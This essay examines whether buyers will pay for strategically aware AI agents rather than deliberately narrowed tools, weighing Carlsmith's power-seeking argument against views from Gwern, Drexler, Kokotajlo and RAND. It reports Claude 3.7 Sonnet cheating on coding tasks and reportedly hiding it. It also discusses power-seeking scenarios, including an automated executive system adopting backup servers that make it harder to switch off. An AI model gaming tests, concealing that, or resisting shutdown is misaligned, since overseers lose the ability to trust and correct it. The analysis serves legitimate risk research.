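# Commercial incentives to deploy strategically aware AI over deliberately narrowed systems

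## What strategic awareness is, and what it means to narrow a system

In writing about AI risk, strategic awareness is a system's capacity to plan with a reasonably accurate understanding of power, meaning what more money, computing capacity or influence over people would make possible and what would follow from trying to get them. Some arguments that advanced AI could escape human control depend on the forecast that firms, governments and ordinary users will pay for systems with this capacity. On this view, a narrowed system, one whose makers or owners have deliberately limited what it knows, what it may do or what it aims at, will lose customers to rivals without those limits. Other writers expect specialised, bounded products to handle most tasks at lower cost and with less trouble. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, since "strategic" and "narrow" each have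 several meanings in this debate.

A manufacturer that wants to automate its buying could install an agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps rather than only answering) that collects quotes for steel brackets, checks them against the specification and orders the cheapest. Or it could install one that also estimates how badly each supplier needs the order, whether a competitor is about to book the same factory capacity, and how much the manufacturer gives away by accepting too quickly. Products of the second sort already exist. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart has deployed negotiating agents from the company Pactum for small contracts across thousands of suppliers. The paper tests language models in this role with a bargaining game in which a buyer and a seller exchange offers over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows how strong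 demand is. Any offer may reveal that information, so to bargain well the buying agent has to track what the seller will infer from each offer, as well as how much each side loses from another round of delay. None of this requires misconduct, meaning lying, breaking agreements or fixing prices.

Most people would guess that the second agent is worth more to the manufacturer. Whether it is strategically aware is a further question.

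### Carlsmith's definition

The standard definition of strategic awareness comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and builds on the concept of agentic planning. A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans towards an objective using a model of the world. Carlsmith's typical case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it; a thermostat does nothing close enough to count. An agentic planner is strategically aware if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could answer two questions roughly as well as a person. One is about the effects of getting more computing power, and the other is about the effects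 of trying to keep people from switching it off. The system must also use the models behind those answers when it makes its plans.

Two of Carlsmith's examples fail the test. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does plan agentically, but its model of the world stops at the edge of the board. The self-driving cars of 2021, as he understood them, combined route planning of the kind a map application does with short-range predictions of what other road users would do, and neither seemed broad enough to answer his questions. (He added that he had not investigated the cars.)

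By this standard, the bargaining agent could fall on either side. A program with a good mathematical model of one supplier's costs and patience would resemble AlphaGo, which is strategic in the game theorist's sense but has no representation of anything outside the game. A general language model doing the same job also represents many things that buying brackets doesn't require, such as what budgets, lawyers and off-switches are. A manufacturer that looked only at the savings might not be able to tell which kind of system it had.

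Strategic awareness requires a system to use its models in planning, as well as to have them. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour that results from planning, and notes that a language model might be able to plan but produce its output some other way. A current chat model can write a sensible answer to either of his test questions, which shows that it has the knowledge but not how much that knowledge affects what it does.

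### Where incentives enter the argument

The definition comes from an argument with six premises about what will happen by 2070. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build systems that combine agentic planning and strategic awareness with advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. The third is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The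 fifth is that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so the difficulty of making APS systems safe matters little if few people want them.

Critics have mostly targeted the argument's other premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists objections to all six premises except the second, which he labels "Incentives". One can doubt that such systems are feasible, that the disempowerment would be of the worst kind, or that it would be a catastrophe, and his paper attacks the case for the premises about alignment and power-seeking. Carlsmith was not certain of Incentives, though, and allowed that APS systems might never become an important part of the economy.

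Carlsmith also uses the word "incentive" more broadly than an economist might expect. Suppose people pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make one is with flammable wood. He would then say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay as much, or more, for a table that did not burn.

Strategic awareness in this sense could reach the market by three routes. The first, to which Carlsmith gives the most weight, is usefulness, since many tasks that people want done seem to need strategic awareness or to go better with it. Second, the available training techniques may produce it. The most efficient way to automate a wide range of jobs may be to train one broad learner and then adapt it to each job, and training on huge quantities of internet text seems unlikely to keep a system ignorant of its own strategic position. Third, strategic awareness might arise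 as a by-product of sophistication. A system trained only to predict text could develop internal planning that its makers neither wanted nor noticed, or could infer strategically important facts from harmless-looking ones.

Of the three routes, only usefulness is a claim about what buyers want; the other two describe what they may get even if they didn't ask for it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a related distinction about agency. It leaves open whether a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but finds it likely that people will choose to build increasingly agentic systems. The difference between what buyers want and what they merely get is hard to see in sales figures. A firm that buys a purchasing agent built on a general language model may have wanted an agent that understands leverage, or it may have wanted one that reads invoices in forty languages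 and got the understanding of leverage as well. In the second case, a vendor who found a cheap way to leave that understanding out would lose no business and might win some.

### Three ways to narrow a system

"Narrow", like "incentive", is an unclear word. Carlsmith groups methods of restraining a powerful system by whether they control its capabilities, its circumstances or its objectives, and the same grouping works for methods of narrowing one.

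A narrow model lacks broad knowledge of the world and of its own situation, because its makers either never trained that knowledge in or removed it. AlphaGo is one example, and a bracket-buying program trained only on catalogues and price histories would be another.

A restricted deployment uses a general model but confines it with fixed workflows, limited permissions and human approval. The manufacturer could give a full-strength language model access to the quotes but no authority to place an order. Carlsmith compares this to paying a contractor called Bob for his work without giving him access to the company bank account. The most restricted form is tool AI, which gives information or recommendations and leaves every action to a person.

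One way to narrow a system is to limit its objective, for example to buying specific brackets at the lowest delivered price by Friday, with no stake in next year's prices. A short horizon removes much of the reason to acquire power. Carlsmith observes in the 2025 essay that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into extra computers, even if they would help. He sees no strong argument that AIs with unbounded horizons would be commercially useful, but he grants that some jobs, such as helping a company grow over five years, require fairly long ones.

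A system can be narrow in one of these ways and not in the others. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, ExxonMobil, grades its AI systems on two five-level scales, one for what a system can do and one for what it may do. One deployed system repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. When told to find and fix gaps, it can detect them, diagnose the cause from job logs and launch the repair, which puts it at the fourth level of capability. The company runs it at the third level of permission, with a person approving consequential steps, because a bad repair job can corrupt data further down the line. A second system supports oil-field engineers who face about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. It can act under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, because nobody can reverse a wrong choice of equipment once it is down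 the well. Zheng and colleagues compare this with an employee who can do a task alone but still needs a signature.

These cases are good evidence that a large buyer will pay for capability and then decline to use all of it. They are not cases of a firm knowingly confining a strategically aware model, because neither grade measures strategic awareness. The permission level also doesn't change the underlying model. A general model with no authority to order brackets could still answer Carlsmith's two questions and draw on the answers in its recommendations.

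A narrow model can also be deployed very loosely. For example, a reordering program that has information only about stock levels and prices could place a thousand orders a day with no one monitoring it.

A system made of narrow components can plan strategically even if none of the components does. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several limited systems: one proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another splits them into sub-tasks. The ExxonMobil data system is a mild real example, since each of its component agents is rated at only the third capability level, while the whole system is rated at the fourth. A vendor who advertises narrow components has therefore said little about whether the product as a whole is narrow.

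### What the evidence measures

Evidence about AI agents often doesn't distinguish between autonomy, general capability and strategic awareness. Autonomy is how far a system operates without a person's involvement. General capability is how well it performs, and over how wide a range of tasks. Strategic awareness concerns the content of the models it plans with. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow capability. It describes one research agent at five levels of autonomy, from one where the user directs the work to one where the user only observes, with the same underlying model and user request each time. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses separate scales for autonomy and generality.

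*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the tests that researchers use and finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. It groups the field's tests under environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence, with no category for strategic awareness. A chart of agents completing ever longer tasks, or a survey of how many firms have bought agents, is only indirect evidence of strategic awareness. It relies on the inference that long commercial tasks probably need some grasp of who holds power over what. This is plausible, but it assumes much of what the commercial claim is meant to prove.

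Researchers have come closer to measuring a related property, situational awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) defines this as a system's awareness that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. The review lists it as the counterpart of Carlsmith's strategic awareness. The two overlap, but a system could recognise that it was being tested and still have a poor idea of what money can buy. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) uses "strategic awareness" more narrowly than Carlsmith does, for the fourth of five levels of situational awareness, at which a system reasons about what its outputs mean for its own future existence, modification or deployment. Carlsmith's sense also covers power over people and the world at large.

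Situational awareness, a property close to strategic awareness, is also hard to measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies covering eight properties, and situational awareness was the only one the evidence weighed against on balance. The studies that reported it could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. The verdict also ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible", depending on how strictly the evidence was scored. The studies stop at models from mid-2025, so the rating offers little evidence about the systems on sale at the end of 2026 and more about the tests.

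### The claim in two parts

The commercial claim has two parts. The first is that buyers want strategically aware models and will choose them over narrow ones even when the narrow ones are good at the task. The second is that buyers will give those models permissions and objectives broad enough for their strategic awareness to affect what they do.

Either part could be true without the other. The manufacturer might pay extra for an agent that can recognize a supplier's weak position, but only allow it to write a memo about it. Or the manufacturer might buy a general model for its reading skills, with no interest in strategic awareness, and let the model place orders because human approval was slow. Strategic awareness would then be an unsought property of the purchase, like the table's flammability, but in a system with authority to spend money.

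Carlsmith's second premise does not fit either part exactly. He counts a system as deployed once it has real-world influence, even if that influence runs through people who follow its instructions, so an advisory purchasing agent already counts as deployed. This makes sense because, as he points out, it may not matter whether a person or a machine performs a step that does not meaningfully constrain what the whole system does. A purchasing manager who approves every recommendation unread adds no such constraint. The engineers at ExxonMobil are supposed to add one. Zheng and colleagues justify the advice-only setting on the ground that a failure then takes the form of a flawed recommendation, which a reviewer can catch.

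Commercial purchasing agents already operate with approval rules, cost databases, escalation procedures and human sign-off. Liang and Xu deliberately left these out of their experiment to see how the models bargain without them. Such results bear on the first part of the claim because they show what a buyer might gain from a model that anticipates the other side. Assessing the second part requires looking at how often the human approver refuses to sign off.

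## The case that buyers will pay for strategic awareness

People who expect buyers to pay for strategic awareness usually start from the tasks buyers value most. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives examples such as creating and selling profitable products, running successful experiments, and achieving political and military goals. Carlsmith argues that these tasks require finding actions that lead to a particular result in a complicated, unfamiliar environment, with few chances to learn by trial and error. Their subtasks, such as gathering information, talking to stakeholders and allocating resources, often require the same thing. Planning with a model of the world is a very general way to do this.

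Strategic awareness matters because most of these environments contain other people with money, authority and plans of their own. Carlsmith connects it to a basic capacity to "understand what is going on". A system in charge of a product launch would do better if it knew that a regulator could block the launch, a large retailer could demand better terms and a rival could cut prices the same week. A company that wants to win in business, or a government that wants to win a war, has a reason to buy a planner that can recognise and use such sources of power.

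The argument also covers systems that only make predictions or recommendations. They still have to choose what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow, and Carlsmith thinks planning may help there too. For example, a manufacturer that never lets its purchasing model place orders could still want one that detects when a supplier has lost its biggest customer.

Carlsmith put the Incentives premise at 80%, assuming that such systems become feasible. In May 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, put it at 90%. The same group gave the whole argument for catastrophe only a 1% chance, against Carlsmith's original 5%, so someone can accept the commercial premise and still think the conclusion very unlikely.

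Most of Carlsmith's remaining 20% comes from doubt about this style of reasoning. He thinks arguments of the form "people do this task using that ability, so an AI will need the ability too" have a poor track record. In 2021, for example, it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the video game StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to take high-level planning. A list of valuable jobs that people do with strategic awareness is suggestive, but it can't show that a machine would need it too.

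### The cost of waiting for a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern makes a case based more on what customers want than on what a task requires. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should remain a tool. Gwern argues that people put up with advice because they can't yet buy the result. Map applications, for example, give us directions when "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving".

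The economic half of the essay uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let *h* be the share of the time that people take, and let *s* be the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose buying a batch of brackets used to take ten hours, including two for a manager's review, so *h* is 0.2. If AI does the other eight hours of work ten times as fast, the purchase takes two hours and 48 minutes, a gain of about 3.6. Even if the AI took no time, the manager's review would still take two hours, so the gain can't exceed 5. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, in which firms compete over tiny fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay there, the gain can't exceed 2.

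The pressure to remove the person increases as the AI improves. If AI could also do the manager's part ten times as fast, the purchase would take one hour, 2.8 times faster than with the manager in place. If the AI worked a hundred times as fast as people, removing the manager would make the purchase about 21 times faster. Gwern concludes that a firm may eventually replace the person with an AI that is worse in many respects, because it is so much faster or cheaper. The essay describes something similar in the US drone programme, where the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its aircraft and there were signs that operational pressure was leading overseers to approve decisions without scrutinising them.

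The calculation is right, but its commercial importance depends on how much the buyer loses by waiting. A trading firm that waits loses the trade, but a manufacturer that needs its brackets by Friday may lose nothing if an order sits in a queue until after lunch. Full automation would then save the manufacturer only two hours of a manager's pay. The firm can also reduce *h* by having the manager check only the one order in ten most likely to go wrong. The average purchase would then take about an hour, the same as under full automation.

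Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because the freedom to choose actions helps a system learn. An agent can select which examples to study, decide how long to work on a hard problem and look things up. AlphaGo first learned by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that no human game contained. If this pattern is general, a buyer who wants only answers may still get the best ones from a system trained to act. However, choosing training examples is a much narrower kind of action than running a purchasing department, and self-play taught AlphaGo nothing about the world beyond the board.

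### Whether an agent can always match a tool

The essay includes what Gwern calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can choose just to report its answer, as a tool does, so it performs as well as the tool when action is unhelpful and can do better when action helps. Gwern adds that for this to hold, the agent needs enough data to learn when it should stop acting and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

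The math behind this argument is sound, since adding an option never makes the best available choice worse. But the agent may not make the best choice. Suppose that letting the bracket agent order without approval saves $20 of a manager's time per order, and that a bad order the manager would have caught costs $5,000. The buyer then loses money if more than one order in 250 goes wrong this way, and an agent that is excellent by most standards could still exceed that rate.

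For many buyers, the option to act costs money even when the agent doesn't use it, but the proof treats the extra options as free. A firm that gives software access to its bank account has to secure and monitor that access even on days when the software only writes memos. Its auditors and insurers can't assume that the agent will hold back when it should. If a bad order ends in a lawsuit, the firm may also have to explain why it removed the manager.

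The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 1*, a survey of AI agents in 2026, describes fixed automation as a framework around agentic systems that gives users control over what would otherwise be left to the model. The main reason it gives is reliability, because agents are powerful but often too unpredictable.

According to *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, an agent's costs grow faster than the length of its task because errors accumulate, while a person's costs grow in proportion to the length. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each hour of work without an error that forces it to start over. It will need two attempts on average to finish a one-hour task, and sixteen to finish a four-hour task. If every failed attempt runs to the end, the longer task costs 32 times as much as the shorter one, where a person would charge four times as much. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of both tasks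 but doesn't change the ratio between them.

Agents that stay on track for longer do help, and they have been arriving quickly. The research organisation METR measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete half the time. It put that length at about one hour in March 2025, and its measurements show exponential growth. This growth greatly helps anyone selling agents for jobs in which failures cost little and are easy to spot, but it helps the manufacturer less, who needed 249 good orders out of 250.

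Gwern anticipates some of this and grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but holds that "the pressure will always be there". The essay's prediction that buyers will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse" is more modest than the proof suggests and easier to defend.

### Agents against people with tools

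In practice a skilled person uses the tool, so it may be better to compare an agent with a person and tool together. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who rejects K. Eric Drexler's vision of an economy built on specialised AI services, expects that once human-level agents are possible, they will outcompete the human-and-tool teams of the day in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge. He argues that better tools wouldn't give the teams an advantage, because the agents could use the same tools, and that AI could do the person's share of the work faster and better. On this view, as AI grows more powerful, the team can keep up only if the person doesn't interfere with the AI's work.

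Kokotajlo compares a person working with an AI to a passenger in a vehicle. A dirt bike needs its rider's strength and balance, but in most powerful vehicles the people on board are dead weight. He and Gwern both also cite chess. When people first teamed up with computers, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to check for blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters could win by picking among the machine's suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

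Chess favours the agent more than most businesses would, because the rules never change, practice takes few resources, and nobody has to answer to shareholders for a mistake. The argument also depends heavily on what "human-level" means. Kokotajlo accepts that an agent could be superhuman overall and still clearly worse than people at some important skills. If a person is better at even one important step and the agent can hand it over quickly, a team that includes the person should beat the agent alone. People also contribute things other than skill, such as a manager's authority to commit the company with a signature, which an agent doesn't gain by forecasting steel prices better.

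Kokotajlo describes his argument as a set of analogies, intuitions and models, with no proof or decisive study behind it. He predicts what would happen by default at a level of AI where people no longer improve the result, and he allows that regulation could reserve some tools for people.

### Customers who ask for initiative

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, treat the demand for agents as an observed fact. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that AI companies are making their products more agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. They add that longer tasks require more initiative, so a customer who asks for a bigger job is in effect asking for a more independent AI.

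Most of the commercial evidence cited for this case comes from sellers. It includes a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and announcements by Microsoft, xAI and Google. These show what companies hoped to sell. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives something closer to a customer's account in *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026). Clark plans to build "lieutenant agents" that will hand out work overnight, and expects to end up with many agents "guided by some ever higher level impression of my personality and goals". He is an unusual customer and has an interest in such products succeeding, but most people who have managed a good assistant have probably wanted the same thing.

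Models can also take initiative in ways that no customer requested. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. Neither Anthropic nor the users wanted this. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the training, which rewarded models for cheating that went undetected. Buyers may be willing to pay for a model that takes initiative to finish a job, and to pay more for one that won't fake the result, but vendors may have trouble supplying the initiative without the faking.

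### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the US research organisation RAND, estimates how much an economy might gain from agents. It compares two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people work and do research but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems work at least as well as people, and firms can create more of these systems by buying computing hardware.

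Tool World and Agent World start with the same population, capital and technology. Output depends on capital, labour and the stock of ideas, and new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, each agent does the work of one to ten people, and agents also do research themselves. The number of agents can start to grow faster than the stock of hardware in some year between 2026 and 2030. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing different values for the uncertain quantities each time.

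Agent World grew faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median run. By 2045 its GDP was, on average, about 3.6 times that of Tool World, but a minority of runs with explosive growth greatly raised that average. The median gap, compounded over twenty years, gives an economy only about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly a tenth of a percentage point a year, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

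As Sytsma acknowledges, the model's setup mostly determines the direction of the result, because Agent World can grow its workforce faster than its human population and Tool World can't. Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved the problems of safety and alignment, that the economy adjusts without friction, and that agents are perfect substitutes for human workers. The size of the gap depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing hardware can support. Sytsma had no direct evidence for this number and let it vary by a factor of a thousand. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) finds that other forecasters' projections of AI's addition to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%.

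Even a reliable GDP figure wouldn't show what buyers will pay, because a gain to society can differ from a firm's profit. If every manufacturer can buy the same purchasing agent from competing vendors, most of the savings will probably reach customers as lower prices. A firm can also profit without any increase in total output. If an agent negotiates a dollar off the price of each bracket, the manufacturer gains what the supplier loses. Such gains are among the most likely rewards of strategic awareness, but Sytsma's model doesn't include them.

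The same gap between public and private interest affects Sytsma's estimates of the value of caution. To make up for the output lost by 2045, Tool World's safety and other benefits would need to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much risk a planner will accept. Enabling agents to start multiplying one year earlier would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP. A government could reasonably weigh these sums against each other, but no company would receive or pay more than a small fraction of either.

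### Awareness or only autonomy

Much of this case supports autonomy but not strategic awareness. By Amdahl's law, waiting for a person limits how fast the whole process can run, and the limit is the same whether the software understands power or only price lists. High-frequency trading systems are among the most autonomous in commercial use, yet their owners tightly restrict what they can do. The chess programs that made their human partners redundant model nothing beyond chess. Gwern's proof is about the option to act, Clark wants agents that understand their user, and Sytsma's model counts workers regardless of what they know about power. All of these arguments could be correct in an economy that ran on narrow models with very broad permissions.

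Carlsmith's claim about levers of power concerns strategic awareness, and so does part of Kokotajlo's explanation of why agents win. Kokotajlo argues that gathering knowledge, money and power, and using them to gather more, is a good way to achieve almost any difficult goal. A system that deliberately follows this strategy has to understand what those resources make possible.

*Tools want to become agents* adds an argument that applies even to software with no permissions. Suppose a company asks an advisory system for the best plan that its money, energy and influence will allow. The system is itself one of the company's resources, so the best plan may well give it a larger role. To find that plan, the system has to represent what it could do with more access, which is close to Carlsmith's test question about computing power. The company can still refuse, or tell the system to leave itself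 out of its plans, but either choice leaves the company with a worse plan.

Autonomy may also create demand for strategic awareness. A purchasing manager who reviews orders knows, for example, which supplier would walk away if pushed and which one is bluffing. If the firm removes the manager to save time, it loses that understanding unless the software has it. The loss might be small enough to ignore when the firm is buying brackets, but a firm that automated a merger negotiation would probably notice it immediately.

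## The case that bounded, specialised systems will win

People who expect bounded systems to win think most buyers will choose narrow products. A firm that wants help with a merger, for example, could keep its negotiators and buy them better advice. On their view, buyers want particular jobs done, each with a budget and an end, and a product built for one job is easier to test, price and replace than an agent that could do almost anything.

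Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for AI built as a tool in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about AI with goals of its own. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Tool AI* summarises the proposal. Karnofsky agreed that a general AI acting as an agent would be dangerous, but thought nobody needed to build one. His example, in the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can without having any "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It scores the possible routes, displays the result and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky distinguished this kind of tool, which has no goals, from an "oracle", a question-answering AI whose makers confine it because they fear its goals.

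The example shows that software can be very good at a task without being an agent. It is weaker evidence of what customers want because, as Gwern argues, people may accept directions only until they can buy a ride instead.

### Services in place of a single agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, turned the idea into a model of a whole economy, which he calls comprehensive AI services. He argues against the belief that very advanced AI will take the form of an AGI agent, a single autonomous system with fully general abilities. In a chapter titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", he starts from the observation that AI is valuable for the services it performs. Different services call for different abilities, and developing a new service is itself a service that AI can increasingly provide. A large enough collection of services could therefore do anything an AGI agent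 could. If so, a buyer gains nothing from having all those abilities in one agent.

A buyer who chooses one general system may also lose the benefits of having independent suppliers. A manufacturer of steel products could instead buy a quote reader from one vendor, a price forecaster from another and a contract checker from a third. If the forecaster keeps getting steel prices wrong, the manufacturer can replace only that tool, or pay a competing vendor to look for its faults. Drexler puts great weight on this independence because review and adversarial testing both depend on having more than one supplier. He also expects competition to keep services focused on their tasks, since a contract checker that spent computing time on its own future would cost more to run than one that only checked contracts.

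Part of the argument is true by definition, because Drexler's services include one that coordinates all the others behind a seamless interface. A firm that bought this coordinator might be buying a strategic agent that Drexler would call a service. He acknowledges that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

Drexler's argument is about what most buyers need, but some buyers may want the kind of system he thinks has no compelling value. Someone who just wants more money might pay a lot for a system that looks for ways to earn it, with no fixed task and little supervision. Drexler concedes that people may well build such "money-maximizers", and that AGI will probably arrive unless someone prevents it, because so many people want to create it.

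### Who keeps the strategic decisions

Drexler agrees with Gwern that waiting for a person can take too long. In missile guidance and financial trading, he expects the advantages of speed to push people towards letting AI control actions directly. He expects the opposite for strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, there is more time and people may disagree about what counts as success. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose from.

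Suppose a merger takes 400 hours of work, and the chief executive spends four of them choosing between proposals. By Amdahl's law, speeding up the rest of the work could make the merger at most 100 times faster, which is more than most mergers could use. An executive who needed to move faster could also choose quickly from a set of good options, or approve in advance a strategy that allows fast responses. Drexler's example of such a strategy is US nuclear strategy, which officials revise over decades but which provides for retaliation at very short notice. He predicts that senior decision-makers will keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

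His chapter on oversight extends this to faster work by arguing that people can guide and monitor a process from outside its main loop, without slowing it down by taking part in every step. However, Drexler makes this argument about basic AI research, and says that applications in the outside world raise different concerns. A researcher can discard a bad algorithm, but a purchasing manager who notices a bad order afterwards may already owe the supplier money.

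Choosing among options that an AI system proposes also protects the executive only if the system presents them fairly. Drexler worries that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good, and compares them to foods that stimulate appetite whether or not they are healthy. A vendor could gain customers by selling an adviser that tells executives what they want to hear.

The adviser still has to understand power. To propose good merger terms, it must know what a board seat or control of a supplier would make possible. Drexler accepts this, and argues in another chapter that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still perform a narrow task, as in machine translation. He is therefore predicting that buyers will withhold permissions, which could happen even if every adviser on the market were strategically aware.

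### Whether the task needs the ability

A bolder claim is that most valuable work won't need strategic awareness at all. Carlsmith collected reasons for this view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, many of them from an unpublished document by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Translating languages and classifying proteins, for example, don't seem to require agentic planning or an understanding of power. Specialisation helps in many settings, such as factory work, and a specialist may have less need to understand the whole. The dangers of strategically aware systems, and the possibility that they deserve moral concern, are further reasons to choose other systems, though Carlsmith doesn't expect every buyer to care about either.

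He also suggested that the AI systems of 2021, which mostly lacked planning or strategic awareness, might be a clue to what would sell later. Developers now sell agents that carry out long tasks, so the 2021 systems were a poor guide on planning. Daniel Kokotajlo, reviewing the report, had already parodied this reasoning by pointing out that the earliest steam engines were too heavy to move themselves, which someone could have taken as a clue that engines would always stay in one place.

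Kokotajlo also disputed the claim that people have usually been wrong when they inferred that AI would need the abilities humans use. He noted that self-driving cars did need path-finding and image recognition, and that the best board-game programs do search through possible moves. He suspected that people remember the failed predictions because researchers are drawn to problems that turn out to have shortcuts. A commenter replied that people treated chess as a central test of intelligence long before a computer could play it well, so finding a shortcut there is fair evidence that such intuitions mislead. The commenter also thought that hindsight made Kokotajlo's successful predictions look easier than they were.

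Neither set of examples transfers easily to business. A chess program can win without knowing what its opponent wants outside the game, but much of a merger negotiation is about the other side's money, alternatives and fears. Inferring machine ability from human ability is probably safer in business than it was in chess.

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, his review of the report, Garfinkel argued that planning is not inherently more useful than learning, because a system with enough experience could learn any behaviour that planning would produce. A version of AlphaGo that never simulated future moves could in principle match the standard one if it played enough games. Planning reduces the need for experience, which is often scarce. A company may attempt only a few mergers in a decade, while a Go program can play millions of games against itself. Carlsmith replied that some tasks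 seem impossible without planning, such as landing on a new planet and working out how to build a car from whatever materials are there.

Garfinkel still gave the Incentives premise 80%, the same as Carlsmith, but the only reason he found really compelling was that available techniques might make strategically aware systems the most efficient ones to build. If someone invented a cheaper way to build competent systems without strategic awareness, that reason would no longer apply, though Carlsmith could still argue that customers benefit from strategic awareness.

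Garfinkel also said he would be persuaded that planning can emerge by itself in training if models did dramatically better with more "time to think". Today's reasoning models do improve in this way, which supports that claim. But a model could use the extra time on a geometry problem without representing anything about power.

### The automated chief executive

Carlsmith uses the example of an automated chief executive to test whether specialised components would give a buyer a bounded product. It has separate systems for generating plans, predicting earnings, predicting human judges' approval and splitting up tasks, and none of the four is trying to make the company rich.

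Suppose the manufacturer installs this assembly, and the best-scoring plan that satisfies the predicted judges is to book all the spare capacity at the only two foundries that can cast a part a competitor needs. To score this plan correctly, the earnings predictor has to represent how controlling those foundries would affect the competitor. The rest of the assembly uses that knowledge to choose an action. The combination, which the company designed to plan, therefore plans with strategic awareness, as Carlsmith argues.

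The assembly could act to protect itself even if none of its parts has survival as a goal. If earnings fall whenever the planning system is offline, plans that include backup servers will score well, and adopting them may make the system harder to switch off. The manufacturer could prevent some of this by giving the earnings predictor only costs and delivery times, but then it would never discover the foundry plan and would lose whatever that plan was worth.

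Garfinkel, who suggested the example to Carlsmith, thinks the modular structure may still matter a lot. He points out that the tasks in Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability, such as engineering, are mostly done by large networks of people and software. The International Space Station, for instance, took thousands of people and many pieces of software. If AI does such work in the same way, he expects the problems to be more like those of institutions than of individual minds. Harm might come from how a company connected its systems rather than from how a developer trained any one of them, and keeping people at certain points in the process would look more promising.

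Carlsmith agreed with much of this in his replies. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour by imagining a very large person would often be wrong. He also warned that a buyer might face both sets of difficulties, with opaque models inside an opaque organisation, and that modularity helps only if it makes the system easier to understand or control. The manufacturer's four systems meet that condition if someone with the authority to stop the chosen plan reads it before the last system splits it into tasks; without such a person, the four systems together amount to a strategic planner.

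### Specialised work from general models

Drexler expected specialised services to come from specialised systems. Revisiting his report four years later, he wrote that large language models had shown how one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought the world still looked like one of AI services, since companies adapt general models to particular tasks with extra training and instructions. But he acknowledged that language models significantly weakened his argument that an AGI agent would be needlessly complicated to build, and that general agents might be more accessible than he had thought.

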